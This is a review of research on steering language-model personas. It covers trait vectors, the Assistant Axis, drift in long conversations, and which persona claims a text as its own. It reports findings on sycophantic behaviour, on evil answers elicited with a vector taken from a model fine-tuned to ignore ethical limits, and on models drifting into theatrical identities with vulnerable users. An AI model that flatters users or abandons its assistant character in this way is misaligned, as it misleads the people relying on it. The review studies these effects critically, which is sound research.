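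Several of the traits near the top are realistic rather than theatrical. For example, a patient might take a while to notice that a therapist validates too much or works through a checklist. The top traits are more consistently ones that developers don't want. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural in either model, while six of the seven desirable ones were natural in both. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that the steerable traits are better described as unlike the default assistant than as cartoonish.

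Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two generic traits at once, each at full strength, for all 171 possible pairs. In 40 pairs both traits collapsed, meaning that each fell more than 20 points below the score it reached alone. All 40 combined two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcastic or angry and evil. None of the 51 pairs containing a natural trait collapsed. However, only three generic traits were natural in Qwen3-8B, so those 51 pairs are evidence about only three traits. The model also shows a natural trait without steering, so both traits in such a pair could collapse only if steering destroyed the model's ordinary behaviour. And since every pair was steered at full strength, the experiment doesn't show whether two mild changes would interfere with each other.

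Zeng and colleagues got evil answers from gpt-oss-20b by adding an evil vector to the original model. They had extracted the vector from a version that someone had fine-tuned to ignore ethical limits. The evil score averaged 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. Scores between 0 and 100 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 48.6, so most answers must have been either very evil or not evil at all. When the model refused, it changed course in the reasoning it wrote before its answer.

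### Little room to rise

Patience and resourcefulness start near the top of the scale, so their low gains do not show that steering fails on subtle traits. A trait with baseline *B* can gain at most 100 − *B* points. A natural trait can therefore gain at most 30, and one that starts above 90 can't gain more than 10, however good its vector is.

If steering always closed 45% of the gap between a trait's baseline and 100, a trait starting at 6 would gain 42.3 points, as hyperbole did in Qwen3-8B, while one starting at 91.6 would gain 3.8, the agentic average. These baselines are invented, but they show that the same rule applied to every trait could produce both results.

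The labels also depend heavily on the starting score. Zeng and colleagues tried predicting them from the unsteered answers alone, mainly by checking whether *B* reached 70, and were right for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. This saves computing time, as they point out, but it also means that the steering experiments added little to the division between natural and steerable traits. Some high baselines may also come from the questions. One question for humour is "Tell me a joke", and even an assistant with no particular sense of humour will try to be funny in response.

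Other papers report the same limit. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave three assistants a personality questionnaire. The assistants scored between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on warmth before being prompted to be warm. A prompt describing a warm person raised GPT-4o's score to the maximum of 5.0, a gain of only 0.4. The same approach lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 2.6 points, which a ceiling cannot explain. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports weak effects for traits with very high or very low starting scores, such as agreeableness at 4.2 and neuroticism at 1.6. A trait that starts low has room to rise, so the ceiling can be only part of the reason there too.

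It also doesn't explain the losses in the audit. In gpt-oss-20b, the humour vector reduced humour by 27.4 points and the empathy vector reduced empathy by 8.4. The steering may have been too strong. The gain compares only strengths 0 and 2.5, so a trait that rose at first and then fell would count as a failure. Bas and Novak found this pattern as they increased the strength for their fifty behaviours, and personality traits declined at lower strengths than pirates and other stock characters. Measuring everything at the maximum strength could therefore put subtle traits at a disadvantage.

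Using the final score instead of the gain creates the opposite bias. When Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting, steered personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100 and stock characters averaged 67.1. But a trait that rose from 88 to 91 would have a higher final score than a pirate persona that rose from 0 to 67, despite a much smaller gain. Bas and Novak don't report how high the traits scored without any intervention, so their ranking can't show whether steering changed the traits or the characters more.

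A low final score is more informative than a high one, because a trait that ends low cannot have gained much. Subbiah and colleagues made 36 vectors for writing styles and chose the best strength for each, requiring coherent text where possible. Rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten least successful styles in both of their models. All three are conspicuous and unlike an assistant's usual manner, so exaggeration alone does not make a trait easy to steer. Formal tone and step-by-step structure were among the ten most successful, but a model may already write that way without steering.

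Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controls with random vectors of the same length. A strong push in any direction can garble an answer, and a judge might well score garbled text as hallucination or hyperbole but is unlikely to score it as patience. Part of the ranking could come from this effect. They also ran no systematic tests with negative strengths, which would help with the ceiling. A patient assistant's score has room to fall by 70 points or more, so subtracting the patience vector would show whether it controls patience at all.

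Another weakness is that gpt-oss-20b scored all the answers, including its own. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on answers from a third model and found similar patterns. But the comparison covered only evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and none of the mild traits, where the two judges might agree less.

### Asking for a moderate amount

A better test of subtle steering is to ask for a moderate amount of a trait and see whether the model produces it. Jin and colleagues did this with target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. They trained a small network to do the steering, rather than using a fixed vector. The network takes a description of the trait and computes how to change the activations, and a single setting controls the strength. They measured the trait at thirteen strengths on ten questions, fitted a rising curve to the results, and used it to choose the strength for each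 target. Then they tested those strengths on ten other questions.

Across seven traits and three models, the average score missed its target by 4.7 to 6.2 points. The four sycophancy targets for Qwen3-8B produced scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. When asked about the charm of old buildings, the model called the question nuanced at the lowest setting and began with "Oh, absolutely!" at the highest. So a trait from the exaggerated list can have usable intermediate levels.

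The method was less accurate for subtle levels of a trait. Averaged over the individual results that Jin and colleagues report, the error is 7.5 points for a target of 20, more than a third of the amount requested, and 5.2 points for the higher targets. Humour in Llama-3.1-8B shows why low levels are hard to hit. Raising the strength from 0.36 to 0.66 increased the score from 9 to 64, while the next 15 points took another 1.9 units. Most of the change happens within a narrow range of strengths, so a small error can make the model joke constantly instead of occasionally.

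The three models could also reach only 22, 20 and 14 of the 28 combinations of trait and target. Optimism had just one reachable target in each model. This is another case of the ceiling problem, because assistants are already fairly optimistic and the method can only add to a trait.

Jin and colleagues targeted the average sycophancy score, so an average of 40 can come from a mix of flattering and neutral answers. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, a user says that smartphones have made people worse at coping with boredom. The answer scored 14.6 at a target of 20 and 83.4 at a target of 40, with nothing in between. They chose this single example for readability, but a user of that assistant would see a sudden change of character.

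Jin and colleagues found that evil was harder to elicit than sycophancy when they tested ordinary persona vectors and counted only strengths at which the text stayed coherent. This partly contradicts the usual picture of villains as easy to elicit. Evil scores peaked at 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3 in Qwen3-8B and 21.2 in Gemma-3-4B, while sycophancy reached 63.6, 89.9 and 86.1. They steered every model at the same layer, which may not have been the best one for evil. Still, Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapses sooner when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, changed by less than half a per cent for every trait except hallucination, so a researcher who checked only such a test would miss the loss of coherence.

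### Sceptics and judges against sycophancy

Jin and colleagues used extreme traits at low strength. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used moderate characters instead. They tested whether vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, from the library that Lu and colleagues had released, would make a model less sycophantic. They compared these vectors, which were not built to reduce sycophancy, with one they made for that purpose from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

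In each of the test's 300 philosophical questions, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log-odds of agreeing, ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability of the agreeing answer and *q* that of the other. On average, the three roles produced a reduction 98% as large as the dedicated vector's in Qwen 3 32B and 68% as large in Gemma 2 27B.

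Counting how often the model actually agreed reverses the order of the two models.

| | Gemma 2 27B: log-odds | Gemma 2 27B: agreement | Qwen 3 32B: log-odds | Qwen 3 32B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| Change with dedicated vector | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Change with sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
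| Change with devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Change with judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |

By this count, the roles did slightly better than the dedicated vector in Gemma, with an average reduction of 9.2 points, and clearly worse in Qwen, with an average reduction of 13.0 points. The judge vector accounts for much of the difference. It lowered Qwen's average log-odds from 3.00 to 1.30, or from odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of agreeing to about 4 to 1. Agreeing is still the more likely answer, so the model's choice seldom changes. Because a user would notice the choices, the sceptic is the most convincing of the three roles.

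Kelkar and colleagues included random vectors. In Gemma, these lowered the log-odds by only 0.15 on average, and all three roles were well outside their range. In Qwen, random vectors lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, but their effects varied so much that the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Some of the apparently excellent result in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model, as may some of the dedicated vector's effect.

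The steered model still resembled an ordinary assistant. When a user told Qwen that water is an element, the sceptical version introduced itself as an AI assistant, disagreed respectfully and explained that water is a compound. In a small test of eight true and eight false claims, it gave the right answer on all 16 with either the sceptic or the judge vector, so it was not contradicting everything. These results are better evidence for subtle steering than anything in the 53-trait audit, because the change was useful and the character stayed close to the default assistant.

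The names of roles were a poor guide to their effects, however. Steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably make Gemma more sycophantic. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from those roles. Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of their averages partly for that reason.

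## The Assistant Axis: a map drawn from 275 roles

The sceptic and judge vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested came from a set covering hundreds of characters, which Lu and colleagues released in January 2026. Lu and colleagues had a different aim: to find out how characters differ inside a model and where the default assistant lies among them. In the three models they studied, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones. They called a closely related direction the Assistant Axis. Other researchers now use it to measure how far a model has moved from its default, so it matters whether a less colourful list of characters would have produced the same direction.

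### From roles to components

Lu and colleagues worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to hive and leviathan, and Claude also wrote five system prompts for each. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, then answered the same 240 questions in every role, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under all five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The default assistant also gave 1,200 answers, either without a system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

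The judge labelled an answer "fully role-playing" if the model took on the character without mentioning that it was an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the model still called itself an AI but showed some features of the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the other answers. For each role, they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the answers in each group. A role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This gave 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

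"The Assistant Axis" then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. Four components accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which is few for spaces with thousands of dimensions. The roles at the two ends of each component suggest what it represents.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, bard → engineer, analyst | bohemian, trickster → evaluator, reviewer | ghost, leviathan → reviewer, consultant |
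| Second | chef, amateur → synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive → amateur, teenager | swarm, hive → teenager, amateur |
| Third | philosopher, composer → tutor, instructor | caregiver, counsellor → hacker, spy | idealist, evangelist → robot, mathematician |

The first component is very similar in all three models. When Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role aligned with it, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but neither correlated with Gemma above 0.61. On the third, even Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56.

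This analysis did not include the default assistant. Lu and colleagues located it afterwards on a scale for each component, with the most extreme roles at 0 and 1. The assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine, where 0.50 is the exact middle.

This is a problem for anyone studying subtle variations in character. The difference between a warm assistant and a blunt one looks more like Qwen's third component than its first, and the third component differs between models. Two assistants could have the same score on the first component and still have noticeably different characters.

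Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in activations persona space explains in real use, with 18,777 assistant answers from a public collection of chats. Its components together explained between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model, so the first component alone explains less. Lu and colleagues think the rest of the variance reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

### The axis and what steering along it does

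The Assistant Axis is a simple difference of averages:

*a* = *d* − (1/*k*) Σ *r*ᵢ,

where *d* is the default assistant's average activation and the *r*ᵢ are the *k* "fully role-playing" role vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in every model. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are at right angles, so 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large would be almost at right angles, so the resemblance is strong, but the two directions are not interchangeable.

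Any list of roles gives an axis of this kind, because the default will always differ somewhat from the average role, so the axis's existence is expected. The more interesting result is that the default lies at one end of the first component, even though Lu and colleagues left the default out when they computed that component. The result did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of their models, where the first component also did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. For this reason, they recommend computing the axis as a difference of averages.

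To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near its assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Models usually accept these roles while still describing themselves as an AI. Lu and colleagues tested each role with four system prompts and five questions such as "Who are you?", and a judge decided who seemed to be answering. Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to answer as somebody else. Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role gave its own name. With moderate steering, it became Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it was called C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code".

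The strength of steering changes what the axis appears to mean. Qwen became a plausible human professional when steered moderately away from the assistant, and a mystic only when steered strongly. Llama split about evenly between human and nonhuman identities, while Gemma preferred nonhuman ones, but both wrote mystical, poetic prose at extreme strengths. An experimenter who tried only those strengths would conclude that the opposite of an assistant is a mystic. Steering toward the assistant made models less willing to give harmful answers in character.

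### How the list and the filter could shape the map

The axis depends on which roles are on the list, because Lu and colleagues subtract the average of those roles to compute it. Suppose theatrical roles lie 10 units from the default in one direction, and professional roles lie 2 units from it at right angles to the first. With equal numbers of each, the axis consists of 5 units of the theatrical direction and 1 unit of the professional one. Its cosine is 5/√26 = 0.98 with the theatrical direction and 0.20 with the professional one. If the list had contained only professional roles, the axis would have been the professional direction, which hardly resembles the axis from the mixed list.

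The two directions might also be the same, with a lawyer differing from the default in the same way as a ghost, only less. Both lists would then give the same axis, and the ghosts would just make it longer. The dispute is about which possibility is closer to the truth.

The first component is even more sensitive to the list of roles, because its calculation squares distances. Claude's list includes a leviathan, a wraith, an eldritch being and an egregore (a group mind from occult writing) alongside analysts and reviewers. Including both groups is a good way to cover a wide range, but it also makes the first component likely to capture the gap between them.

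The filter could have the same effect. Qwen's 463 vectors came from at most 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed both a "fully" and a "somewhat" version. By definition, these versions differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI, so including both adds variation between assistant and non-assistant answers, whatever the roles are. The axis uses only the "fully" vectors, which exclude, for example, answers in the lawyer role that begin by explaining that the speaker is an AI. Part of the axis may therefore mark whether the speaker says it is an AI, which would fit the appearance of Alex Carter.

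The filter may do less harm than this suggests, since a plain answer in the role of a lawyer passes as long as it doesn't mention AI. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with prompts and questions in 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. In widely used languages, about 82% of the role-play answers received the highest label. Averaging most of a role's answers is much less selective than averaging only ten, the minimum for keeping a role.

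Yoo and colleagues also showed that the axis doesn't depend on a few particular roles. They built an English axis from 30 roles and 50 questions drawn at random from the original lists, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. But a random draw contains roughly the same proportion of theatrical roles as the full list. In the invented example above, random draws would therefore keep reproducing the theatrical axis without showing what the professional roles have in common.

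### Traits, a base model and unprompted drift

Lu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that bear on this objection. One is a second map, made from 240 traits instead of roles. For each trait, they prompted the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtracted the average activations. The first component looked similar to the one from the roles, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. It correlated above 0.81 between models.

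The pattern does not require fantastical creatures, since the trait list contains none, but it may still require exaggeration. Claude also helped to write this list, which includes manic, zealous and bombastic. A trait stayed in only if enough of its paired prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart on a 100-point scale, which rules out mild versions. Because of the subtraction, the vectors for "calm" and "temperamental" should point in nearly opposite directions, so a list with many such pairs will vary a lot along the line they share.

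The second piece of evidence comes from the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Lu and colleagues recorded the base model's activations on the chat model's filtered answers instead of having it write its own. This similarity is good evidence that assistant training did not create these distinctions, but it doesn't show whether the choice of roles did, because both sets of components come from the same texts.

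Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The steered models described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often, and religious or spiritual callings less often. The direction evidently has a meaning in ordinary text, but this doesn't show that it is the main way characters differ.

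The third piece of evidence is the most relevant to ordinary assistants, because nobody assigned the model a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each target model held 100 conversations per subject with each of three simulated users, for up to 15 turns. In coding, the models stayed close to the default. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three target models moved towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

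So the axis does pick up variation that wasn't requested through a role prompt. But the simulated users were somewhat unusual. Their instructions told them they were playing a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", and one demanded to know what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. In such a conversation, the user is the caricature. A person who asks for advice after a bad week may have a much smaller effect.

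A change of character is also hard to distinguish from a change of subject. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. A sympathetic reply about grief uses different language from a reply about software tests, even if the same character writes both. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report similar evidence from a small experiment in *Where is the Mind?*. They kept Qwen near the assistant end while it wrote its side of a conversation about AI consciousness, but did not intervene while it read the user's messages. Its positions during those messages were almost the same as without the intervention. They suggest that the model uses the direction to represent the user while reading those messages.

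Other tests show that a model's position on the axis affects what it writes. Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations with activation capping, which adds just enough of the axis to keep an activation from falling below a chosen value. In one conversation, Qwen originally told a user whose family was worried about them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it gave measured answers to the same messages. Beckmann and Butlin made a smaller change, of about 15%, to the stored activations of Qwen's earlier answers. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. These are single conversations with dramatic endings, so they show that the axis can matter in a chat, but not how much it usually does.

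Models may also be less stable when coding than 15 turns suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions of agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming project by itself. Some drifted substantially from the usual assistant manner, mainly in their answers about their identity or in their tone. An LLM judge measured this drift from the text, so it may not be the same as movement along the axis.

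### Rebuilding the map from ordinary roles

The most direct test is to make the map again from ordinary professional roles alone. A researcher could draw 200 occupations at random from a census list, ask the same 240 questions and keep every coherent answer. The most important results would be whether the default still lies at one end of the first component and how large the cosine is between the new axis and the published one. If the default moved to the middle and the cosine were low, the published axis would mainly describe the distance between assistants and theatrical characters. If the default stayed at one end and the cosine were high, a developer could use the axis for small changes of character with more confidence.

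*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to this test. It put Lu and colleagues' 240 questions to 75 realistic social roles at five levels of scale, from a worried parent through a hospital administrator to the president of the World Bank. The first component now ran from individuals to large institutions. In Qwen 3 32B, one of the models used for the original map, this component accounted for 46% of the variance and had a cosine of 0.98 with the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles. The default assistant was nearest to the middle level.

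With the same questions and model, a different list therefore changed which difference came first, and the default moved from the edge of the leading difference to the middle. In two smaller models that Qin and colleagues examined, the new direction had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis. This direction may not be entirely new, since the second component of the original Qwen map already ran from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs.

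This is strong evidence that the order of the components depends on the list of roles. It is weaker evidence about what a neutral list would give, because Qin and colleagues chose their roles to span the scale that came out as the first component. Their analysis also describes only differences among the roles, so the default could be in the middle of that scale and still be far from all 75 roles in some other direction.

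In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) found some support for that possibility. They made vectors in two small models for six everyday roles, including a cashier, an athlete, a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. For each question, they subtracted the default assistant's activation from the role's. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a single direction shared by all six, so ordinary roles do have something in common that distinguishes them from the default.

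Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not compare this shared direction with the Assistant Axis, so we don't know whether they are the same. The shared direction may partly reflect the prompts. In Qwen, the role prompt replaced a standard line stating the model's identity, and the absence of that line would affect all six vectors. The researchers could rule out only answer length and a formatting instruction as explanations.

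They also steered Qwen with the shared and role-specific parts of each vector separately. The whole vector raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by 22.8 percentage points, the role-specific part by 16.9 and the shared part by 4.4. They injected the two parts at different sizes, so the comparison is rough. Even so, most of what makes a model answer like a lawyer seems to come from the part specific to that role. If the same is true of warm and sceptical assistants, we can learn little about how they differ from each other by measuring their distance from the default.

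### Other languages and another method

Yoo and colleagues later reconstructed the axis in 30 languages besides English. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Noise can't explain the low Swahili result, because the axes from two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Similarity to the English axis tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web, although Chinese, at 0.621, was an exception.

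This is a problem for anyone who uses the English axis to measure distance from the default. The default assistant in English needed no correction under the limit that Lu and colleagues had set for activation capping. In all 30 other languages, its average position fell below that limit, so capping would have pushed it back towards the English assistant, even though answering in Swahili, for example, does not necessarily change the assistant's character.

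In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the question with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, often with a recognisable meaning. They compared only four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) with the default assistant and with characters in stories that the model wrote. At the three layers they examined in Gemma 3 4B, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the role-play personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the story characters. The model therefore seems to keep much of the assistant when it plays a role, even that of a dog.

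Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate detached answers from immersed ones, which are written from inside a role or story. These features sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion to the default assistant, with no role assigned, and the answers turned theatrical. Gemma changed at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted over several turns. They connect this to the drift along the Assistant Axis, and it is encouraging that a different method, using two quite ordinary human personas, gave a similar result.

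Their selection favours conspicuous effects, though. Every user message expressed one of 25 emotions. They steered with strong coefficients so that a judge could see what each feature did, and kept a feature only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups of tests. A feature that made the assistant slightly more reserved would probably have been excluded.

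## Recognising one's own text: a panel from librarian to dragon

A persona's distance from the default assistant can determine which explanation of a model's behaviour is correct. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B play characters ranging from a librarian to a dragon and asked it, in each role, whether it had written a given text. One rule predicted the librarian's answers well but failed for the dragon, and a different rule worked better for characters far from the assistant.

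### A matrix of claims

The 22 author personas include a professor, a surfer, a samurai and Shakespeare. As each author, the model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles, with only "You are" and the persona's name as its system prompt. The evaluators were the same 22 personas plus the default assistant. As each evaluator, the model read the summaries and answered "Me" or "Someone else". This gives a matrix of 23 × 22 = 506 claim rates,

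*C*(*e*, *g*) = the probability that the model answers "Me" as evaluator *e* to text by author *g*.

The default assistant labelled its own summaries "Me" with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and rejected nearly all those written by humans. The probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 for the pirate's. The model has no memory of writing any of them, so "Me" probably means something like "I could have written this".

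Each persona claimed its own text more often than any other persona claimed it, at an average rate of 0.78. Beyond this, the personas fall into two groups, and they often claimed text from their own group but almost never from the other. One group consists of the default, librarian, professor, robot, academic, alien, philosopher and teenager. The other, more distinctive group includes the poet, pirate, dragon, samurai, wizard, valley girl and Shakespeare. A persona's name is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to the default, since the alien is close to it and the poet is not.

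Claims within the distinctive group can be very lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's text as its own at 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's at 0.30. The dragon claimed the poet's text at 0.96, and the poet claimed the dragon's at 0.18. Similarity alone can't explain these gaps, because it is the same in both directions.

### Entropy as a measure of surprise

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The surprise of the token that actually follows is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Entropy is the surprise the model expects on average before it sees the token:

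*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ ln *p*ᵥ,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *v*. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. With four equally likely words, it is 1.39.

G. uses the average entropy over a summary to measure how surprising an evaluator finds it. Entropy can differ from actual surprise. Suppose the evaluator gives one word a probability of 0.1 and another 0.9. If the first word turned up half the time, the average surprise would be 1.20, although the entropy would still be 0.33. But the two are related. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that more surprising tokens tend to raise the entropy of the model's next prediction.

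In that companion study, G. and Lindsey prompted five models to play a caricature (a pirate) and then a sober character (a scientist). In both cases, each model had lower entropy on its own text than on text by the other models playing the same character. They also tested eight personas within Llama-3.1-70B. Entropy was lowest when the author and the reader had the same persona, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

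However, low entropy alone does not make a model claim it wrote a text. The default assistant had very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but denied writing them.

### Which comparison predicts a claim

Let *H*(*e*, *g*) be the average entropy when the model, as evaluator *e*, reads text by author *g*, and let *A* stand for the default assistant. For the default, a simple comparison with the author works well:

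*H*(*A*, *g*) − *H*(*g*, *g*).

This gap is large when the default is much less certain about a text than its author is. Across the 22 authors, the gap correlated at −0.81 with the default's claims. The author's distance from the default, measured by persona vectors at an early layer, correlated about as strongly, at −0.88 (−0.83 in another passage of the paper).

G. then tested three ways of predicting what the other evaluators would claim.

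| Predictor | Formula | Rule it represents | Evaluators near the default | Distant evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author comparison | *H*(*e*, *g*) − *H*(*g*, *g*) | Reject text that its author finds much easier to predict | Works well | Fails |
| Own entropy | −*H*(*e*, *g*) | Claim text that is easy to predict | Works fairly well | Weak |
| Default comparison | *H*(*A*, *g*) − *H*(*e*, *g*) | Claim text that the default finds harder to predict | Weak | Works best |

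The author comparison correlated at −0.81 with the professor's claims, −0.80 with the academic's and −0.76 with the librarian's. It did not usefully predict the claims of evaluators such as the pirate, dragon, wizard and Shakespeare.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pirate reads one summary by the dragon and one by the librarian.

| Author | Pirate's entropy | Author's entropy | Default's entropy | Author comparison | Default comparison |
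|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Librarian | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The author comparison is the same for both texts, so it can't explain why the pirate would claim one and reject the other. The default comparison separates them because the pirate predicts the dragon's text better than the default does and the librarian's text worse.

G. sorted the 22 non-default evaluators by distance into bands of seven, seven and eight, but the result does not depend on where the bands begin. With distance as a continuous measure, the default comparison predicted better for more distant evaluators (a correlation of 0.54 between distance and predictive success, *p* ≈ 0.01), and own entropy predicted worse (−0.45, *p* ≈ 0.04).

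The distance between evaluator and author predicted claims much less reliably than the distance between the default and the author did. The correlation between evaluator-author distance and claims averaged −0.26 and ranged from −0.74 for Shakespeare to +0.29 for the conspiracy theorist. It was close to zero for the dragon.

### What a narrower panel would have found

If the only evaluators had been librarians, professors and academics, a researcher would probably have concluded that a model recognises its own writing by comparing its uncertainty with the author's, and that the default assistant has no special role. With only pirates, dragons and wizards, the researcher would have rejected the author comparison and concluded that every character judges text against the default. Each conclusion would fit the personas tested but not the others. Averaging over all 22 evaluators would have made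 both comparisons look mediocre.

For a slightly warmer or more sceptical assistant, the nearby evaluators are the better guide. But they provide less independent evidence than three strong correlations suggest. Adding the author comparison to the default comparison cancels the evaluator's own entropy:

[*H*(*e*, *g*) − *H*(*g*, *g*)] + [*H*(*A*, *g*) − *H*(*e*, *g*)] = *H*(*A*, *g*) − *H*(*g*, *g*).

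If the professor reads almost exactly as the default does, the default comparison is near zero and the author comparison is nearly the same as the default's gap, which already predicted the default's claims. The results for the professor, academic and librarian may therefore repeat the default's result. Each correlation also uses only 21 other authors. If these were a random sample of possible authors, the 95% confidence interval for the professor's correlation of −0.81 would run from about −0.92 to −0.58.

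The choice of authors could matter as much as the choice of evaluators. If a pirate persona claims most distinctive texts as its own and rejects most assistant-like ones, its judgements will correlate strongly with any measure that separates the two groups. Repeating the analysis with only distinctive authors would show how much the default comparison explains within that group.

### Is the default really the reference point?

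G. tested whether another persona could take the default's place by substituting each of the other 22 in turn, then ranking all 23 by how strongly they correlated with each evaluator's claims. The default ranked in the top three for seven of the eight distinctive evaluators, compared with about one of eight expected by chance. For assistant-like evaluators, it ranked between 15th and 22nd.

The high ranks are good evidence that the default is a better reference than most characters, but they don't show how much better it is. The librarian might be almost as good. The low ranks partly follow from the formula. When an evaluator is much like the default, subtracting one entropy from the other leaves small differences that may be mostly noise. The result is always zero for the default itself. G. also tried the base model as a reference for the assistant-like evaluators, but it ranked only 11th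 to 19th.

G. suggests, as speculation, that the model is weighing two hypotheses: the current persona wrote the text, or someone else did. For a text *x*, the evidence for the current persona over the default would be

ln *q*ₑ(*x*) − ln *q*_A(*x*),

where *q*ₑ and *q*_A are the probabilities that the evaluator and the default assign to the whole text. Comparing the evaluator with the real author would require knowing who the author is, and the prompt doesn't say. G. argues that the default is always available for comparison because a persona's activations are the default's activations plus a shift.

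That last step is weaker than it looks, because researchers describe personas as shifts from the default only because they chose to subtract the default's activations. They could equally well subtract the librarian's and describe every persona as a shift from the librarian. Danilov and colleagues offer more direct support. In a smaller model, they found that steering certain early-layer features brought the assistant back after a role-play persona had already started replying.

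A simpler possibility is that distinctive evaluators claim any text that is unusual for an assistant, and the default's entropy just measures how unusual it is. This would explain the two groups without the model using the default. It would not explain why the pirate claimed the dragon's text so much more often than the poet did, because the default's entropy on that text is the same for both. Testing the default's entropy alone as a fourth predictor would help show how much of the pattern it explains.

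Evidence that the model revises its estimate of who is writing comes only from theatrical characters. The model answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then measured the model's surprisal on these answers under a generic assistant prompt. Over roughly the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt, and the gap narrowed as the text continued. A slightly warmer assistant might begin its answer almost exactly as the default would, leaving the model little to revise.

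### Correlation, causation and prediction

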